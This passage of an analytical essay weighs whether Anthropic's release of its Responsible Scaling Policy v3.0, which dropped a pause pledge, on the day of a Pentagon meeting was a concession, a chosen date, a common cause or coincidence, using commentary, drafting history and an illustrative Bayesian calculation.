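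Michael gave two declarations for the government in March. In the first, dated March 17, he said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he no longer made that claim and wrote only about the risk from future updates to the model. Because his reasons changed so quickly, he is not a reliable guide to what the Pentagon was thinking in February. Still, he had been Amodei's main counterpart in the talks, and in Lin's account of the declarations he does not say that the Pentagon asked for a change to the RSP or that Anthropic offered one.

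## Four explanations of the timing compared

No court paper or public statement by either side connects the RSP to the dispute, so the case for a link rests mostly on the date. Anthropic might have dropped the pause pledge in v3.0 to placate the Pentagon. It might have already decided on the change and chosen the release date with the dispute in mind. The same politics and competition might have produced both events. Or the two might have fallen on the same Tuesday by chance.

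| Explanation | Who has defended it in public | What one would expect to find if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff*, the anonymous compilation; others only raise the possibility | The change starts after the dispute does, Anthropic tells the Pentagon about it, and the Pentagon eases off |
| Chosen date | Nobody in full; Engadget wrote that Anthropic "chose" the day but gave no clear motive | Anthropic knew about the meeting when it set the date, and handled the release so as to avoid attention or gain sympathy |
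| Common cause | Nobody in full, though several writers supply parts of it | Both events come in the same period, with no particular reason for the same day |
| Coincidence | Anthropic, by implication | Preparations for v3.0 follow their own schedule |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, a common cause could have brought both events into the same few months and left the exact day to chance.

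The people who studied v3.0 most closely did not blame the Pentagon for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about broken promises and competition in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long, critical post of April 1. He thought The Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered the Pentagon dispute and the dropped pledge as separate stories, and attributed the dropped pledge to competition and growing profit incentives. None of the eight comments on an Effective Altruism Forum post of the Axios story about the ultimatum mentioned the RSP, though many of the forum's readers follow Anthropic's safety policy.

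Mowshowitz and the Center for AI Safety disliked the change, so if they had seen signs that Anthropic had surrendered to Hegseth, they would probably have made that damaging charge. But they mainly wanted to know whether Anthropic had broken its word, and had little reason to look into how it chose the release date.

### Concession

Only the anonymous compilation argues outright that Anthropic gave in. It says "the timeline speaks for itself" and calls the company's denial "not credible". Landymore's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point* is more cautious. It says that the timing "can't be overlooked" and that the dispute had put a "critical money faucet" at risk, but it raises capitulation only as an "if" and ends with Kaplan's denial that the company was making a U-turn.

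The contract is a weak motive. Engadget reported that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a $380 billion valuation, so the whole $200 million contract was worth less than 1% of that month's fundraising. The supply chain designation was a much more serious threat, but Anthropic says it first heard of that threat on February 16. If fear of the designation caused the RSP change, Anthropic must have decided in about a week.

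The drafting history makes that unlikely. Kaplan and Karnofsky both describe it, and so does Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, asked when the company had decided that its commitments were not firm, Thomas replied that early discussion of "something like an RSP v3 regime" was widely accessible to staff in January 2025. He added that drafts very similar to the final policy had been even more widely visible for at least three months. Those drafts therefore existed by the end of December 2025 at the latest, and by late November if he wrote this within days of the release.

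January 2025 was well before the Pentagon objected to any of Anthropic's terms. The drafts Thomas described predate Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum and the February threats, but not the first arguments over GenAI.mil in the fall. Thomas works for Anthropic, but many colleagues could read the drafts and could have contradicted him. In the same reply, he criticized the company and himself for making the old commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

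A defender of the concession theory can answer that drafting the changes was different from deciding to adopt them. Amodei made the decision in February, and Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently". A company under threat might well approve something in February that it would otherwise have argued about until summer. The drafting history doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that the dispute could at most have hurried a change that Anthropic was already close to making.

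The Pentagon had also not asked for the change. It wanted two restrictions removed from a contract, and dropping the pledge left both in place. The best counterargument is that the change may have been a goodwill gesture, which an administration that disliked Anthropic's views on AI safety might have welcomed. But there is no sign that Anthropic told Hegseth's team about v3.0. The announcement was also an odd way to please the administration, since Anthropic used it to complain about resistance to regulation and recommended safety standards for the whole industry in the new policy.

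Unlike the changes in RSP 3.0, Anthropic's known concessions concerned what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and Anthropic offered them in the negotiations. It gave up most of its usage restrictions and offered an exception for missile defense.

Amodei's refusal on February 26 also counts against the theory, but less than it might seem to, because negotiators often give up something minor before refusing something important. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. If the pledge was only marketing, it might have been easy to give up.

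Even as marketing, though, the pledge was valuable. Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them would make it harder to trust the company in future and harder for AI labs and governments to trust each other. Dropping the pledge therefore lost Anthropic the trust of some of its natural supporters. If Anthropic had accepted that loss to gain the Pentagon's goodwill, it would have been strange not to mention the change to the Pentagon.

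Several critics also thought the pledge would never hold, in which case Anthropic's leaders needed no push from Hegseth. Oliver Habryka, who had questioned Anthropic employees about the policy for years, called the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and said the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz had the impression that when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it was already deciding mostly by whether it found its own arguments reasonable. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had always broken promises to do something expensive for safety "as soon as the bill comes due". Keeping this pledge might have forced Anthropic to pause, regardless of what the Pentagon did.

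### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left on February 9, and some people saw his departure as a sign of pressure. The technology news site The Decoder wrote that his farewell suggested Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and compared his exit to those of safety researchers who had left OpenAI.

Sharma published the letter as *Why I Left Anthropic*. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in society and inside the company, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not say what the pressures were or where they came from, and he did not mention the RSP, the Pentagon or any customer. He thanked his colleagues for their willingness to "stand for what is good" and said he wanted to write and perhaps study poetry.

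In a footnote, Sharma wrote that he had discussed the pressures in two internal documents, one about planning for "Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds" and the other about transparency and accountability inside the company. He said he would like to share them but was bound by confidentiality agreements. The first title might refer to the RSP, because Anthropic later justified v3.0 partly by the ambiguity of its test results, but it could just as easily refer to something else.

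If Sharma left partly over the policy change, as the compilation's unnamed sources claimed, it is less likely that Anthropic changed the policy under threat. He announced his departure a week before Anthropic says it first heard about a possible designation, so the change he objected to would already have been under way.

People had also read a cause into timing earlier, after the resignation. On February 10, the day after Sharma left, Anthropic updated its RSP page and published the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and some people took the report as a response to his letter. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026), published in India on February 12, pointed out that Anthropic had promised such reports when it launched Opus 4.5, months before Sharma left. The article concluded that Sharma had made no concrete allegation and that "the audience has learned to treat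 timing itself as evidence". Twelve days later, people read a cause into the timing of v3.0 as well.

### A chosen date

Anthropic could have decided on the policy on its merits and still timed the announcement to take advantage of the dispute. Engadget came closest to this view but did not explain what Anthropic stood to gain, and no commentator appears to have argued it in full. Anthropic might have wanted to hide the news behind a bigger story, or to release it while public sympathy for the company would soften the reaction.

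Anthropic did not behave as if it wanted to hide the change. It gave TIME an exclusive with its chief science officer and published more than 100 pages of supporting material. Karnofsky posted a long defense the same day and answered critics. One could reply that an exclusive lets a company tell its side first, and that a dramatic Pentagon story might still crowd out other coverage.

However, the bigger story was also about Anthropic and its safeguards, so each story gave reporters a reason to mention the other. This made the policy change harder to bury than if the bigger story had been about somebody else. Fortune (2026), for example, covered the policy change in its article about the Hegseth meeting, under the heading "Loosening safety commitments". Gizmodo opened by asking whether this was a good time for a company with Anthropic's reputation to make such an announcement, and its answer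 was clearly no.

The sympathy motive fits the reaction a little better. Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises, but in the same post he gave it "meaningful points" for standing up to the Pentagon. He also quoted the journalist Garrison Lovely, who called self-regulation "a farce" but said Anthropic deserved credit for "standing up to authoritarianism". So the dispute may have softened the judgment of some of the harshest critics, but Anthropic need not have intended that. If it had wanted sympathy, it would have done better to wait until Amodei had publicly refused. On February 24 nobody outside Anthropic knew whether he would, and many readers took v3.0 as a sign that he wouldn't.

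To time the story for the day of the meeting, Anthropic would also have had to know about the meeting before offering the story to TIME. That would probably have required a private invitation before Monday's news reports, and there is no evidence of one.

A much weaker version of this explanation is quite plausible. By Monday, Anthropic's leaders knew that Amodei would see Hegseth the next day, and someone probably noticed that the dates clashed and decided to go ahead anyway. TIME already had the story and Karnofsky considered the change urgent, which were both reasons not to delay. In that sense, Anthropic may have kept the release date with the dispute in mind. But keeping a date is different from choosing it, and would tell us little about the company's motives.

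### A common cause

Washington's attitude toward AI regulation can partly explain both events. Anthropic gave the political climate as one reason for v3.0. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, said the changes were a response to an environment "less promising than we'd expected for policy and coordination". Landymore connected that climate to the Trump administration. Amodei had criticized the administration's attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and officials had repeatedly attacked him as a fearmonger. After the talks failed, Amodei told employees that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly for supporting regulation.

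In a related argument, Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) argued that AI governance was gridlocked and that the dispute showed "just how far the Trump administration will go" to bring large technology companies into line. On this view, the government left Anthropic alone with its pause pledge by refusing to regulate, and issued the ultimatum because it would not accept limits from a supplier.

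The compilation contains the clearest statement that one government was behind both events. Anthropic had blamed an "uneven policy backdrop" for the policy change, and the author replied that this backdrop was "itself the product of the administration that issued the ultimatum". The author meant this as proof of surrender, but it supports a common cause at least as well. If the administration's policies gave Anthropic a reason to drop the pledge, the company could have dropped it without any threat from Hegseth.

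Competition may also have contributed to both events. Kaplan cited rivals as a reason for dropping the pledge, and according to the Center for AI Safety, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a robust commitment against releasing AI that it judges highly dangerous. The rivals Kaplan cited were also willing to accept "all lawful uses", which made Anthropic's restrictions look unreasonable to the Pentagon and gave officials alternative suppliers. Anthropic held out longer than its competitors on both safety commitments and military use, and by February it was under pressure to match them.

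The political climate probably made the old policy harder to defend, but it was one reason among several. If Thomas is right, staff were discussing something like v3.0 in January 2025, the month Trump returned to office, so the administration's later AI policies cannot have started the rewrite. Karnofsky gave design flaws as his main reason, and he thought it was already well known by 2026 that regulation was unlikely.

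Shared pressures also don't explain why Anthropic gave up the pledge but kept the two restrictions, since it faced similar pressure over both. The obvious difference is that its leaders had stopped believing in the pledge. Pressures that lasted for a year or more could explain why the two events happened in the same winter, but their falling on the same Tuesday would still have to be due to chance or a deliberate choice.

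### How unlikely was a coincidence?

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which release dates it considered, so this calculation is illustrative. February 2026 had 20 weekdays, counting Presidents' Day. If Anthropic was equally likely to release v3.0 on any of them, for reasons unconnected with the Pentagon, the chance of releasing it on the day of the meeting was 1 in 20, or 5%. If Anthropic avoided Mondays and Fridays, 12 days remain and the chance rises to 1 in 12, or about 8%.

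But the meeting was not the only event that could have made the release look suspicious. Major news of the dispute came on at least six weekdays in February:

- February 16, when an official threatened Anthropic with a supply chain designation
- February 23, when Axios reported that Hegseth had summoned Amodei
- February 24, the day of the ultimatum
- February 25, when Semafor reported the argument over missile defense and Fortune published Kahn's *In its fight with the Pentagon* (2026)
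- February 26, when Amodei refused, as Hendrix records in his timeline
- February 27, when Trump and Hegseth acted against the company

That makes the chance of some overlap 6 in 20, or 30%. People would also have noticed a release that missed major news by a day. CNN mistakenly dated the policy change a day after the ultimatum, and the timing looked no less suspicious. Counting releases one working day before or after major news adds February 13, 17 and 20, which raises the chance to 9 in 20, or 45%.

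January had only two days of major news. Hegseth issued his memorandum on January 9, and he gave a speech that month in which, as Semafor put it, he "hit back". With those two days, the count for both months is 8 of 42 weekdays, or 19%. The figure is lower because the news was concentrated in the last week of February, when there was major news every weekday. Any release that week would have coincided with some of it.

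Bayes' rule shows how much the shared date should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds they would have given before learning the date by a likelihood ratio. Here that ratio is the chance of a February 24 release if Anthropic timed it around the dispute, divided by the chance if it did not. The chance without deliberate timing is 1 in 20, and the chance with it depends on what someone at Anthropic would have been aiming for.

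A reader who trusts Anthropic's denial might give deliberate timing a 5% chance, while one who thinks companies often time bad news might give it 25%. If anyone timing the release would have aimed for the meeting and hit it half the time, and a release not timed deliberately had a 5% chance of coinciding with it, the likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. The first reader's odds then rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of 34%, and the second's rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or 77%.

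| What Anthropic was aiming for, if it timed the release | Chance of February 24 | Likelihood ratio | Reader who started at 5% | Reader who started at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting, with a 50% success rate | 50% | 10 | 34% | 77% |
| Any of the six days of major news, with a 90% success rate | 15% | 3 | 14% | 50% |
| Any weekday from February 16 to 27 | 10% | 2 | 10% | 40% |

The last row is the most realistic. Anthropic could have aimed for the meeting only if it knew about it before settling the date, and for days of major news only if it predicted them. The last row requires only that Anthropic expected the dispute to continue for two weeks. On that assumption, the shared date doubles the odds that the timing was deliberate, a real but small effect. The two readers still disagree, mainly because they started with different views of how companies behave. Both should then lower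 their estimates somewhat, because Anthropic sought publicity for the change and gained little from the timing.

The date matters less for the concession theory, which is about why Anthropic changed the policy. If Anthropic wanted to placate Hegseth, it could have told him about the change privately on any day before the deadline and published the text when ready. Even if it needed a public gesture, any weekday from February 16 to the deadline would have worked, so the likelihood ratio is again about 2 at most. At that ratio, someone who gave a concession a 2% chance beforehand would end up at about 4%.
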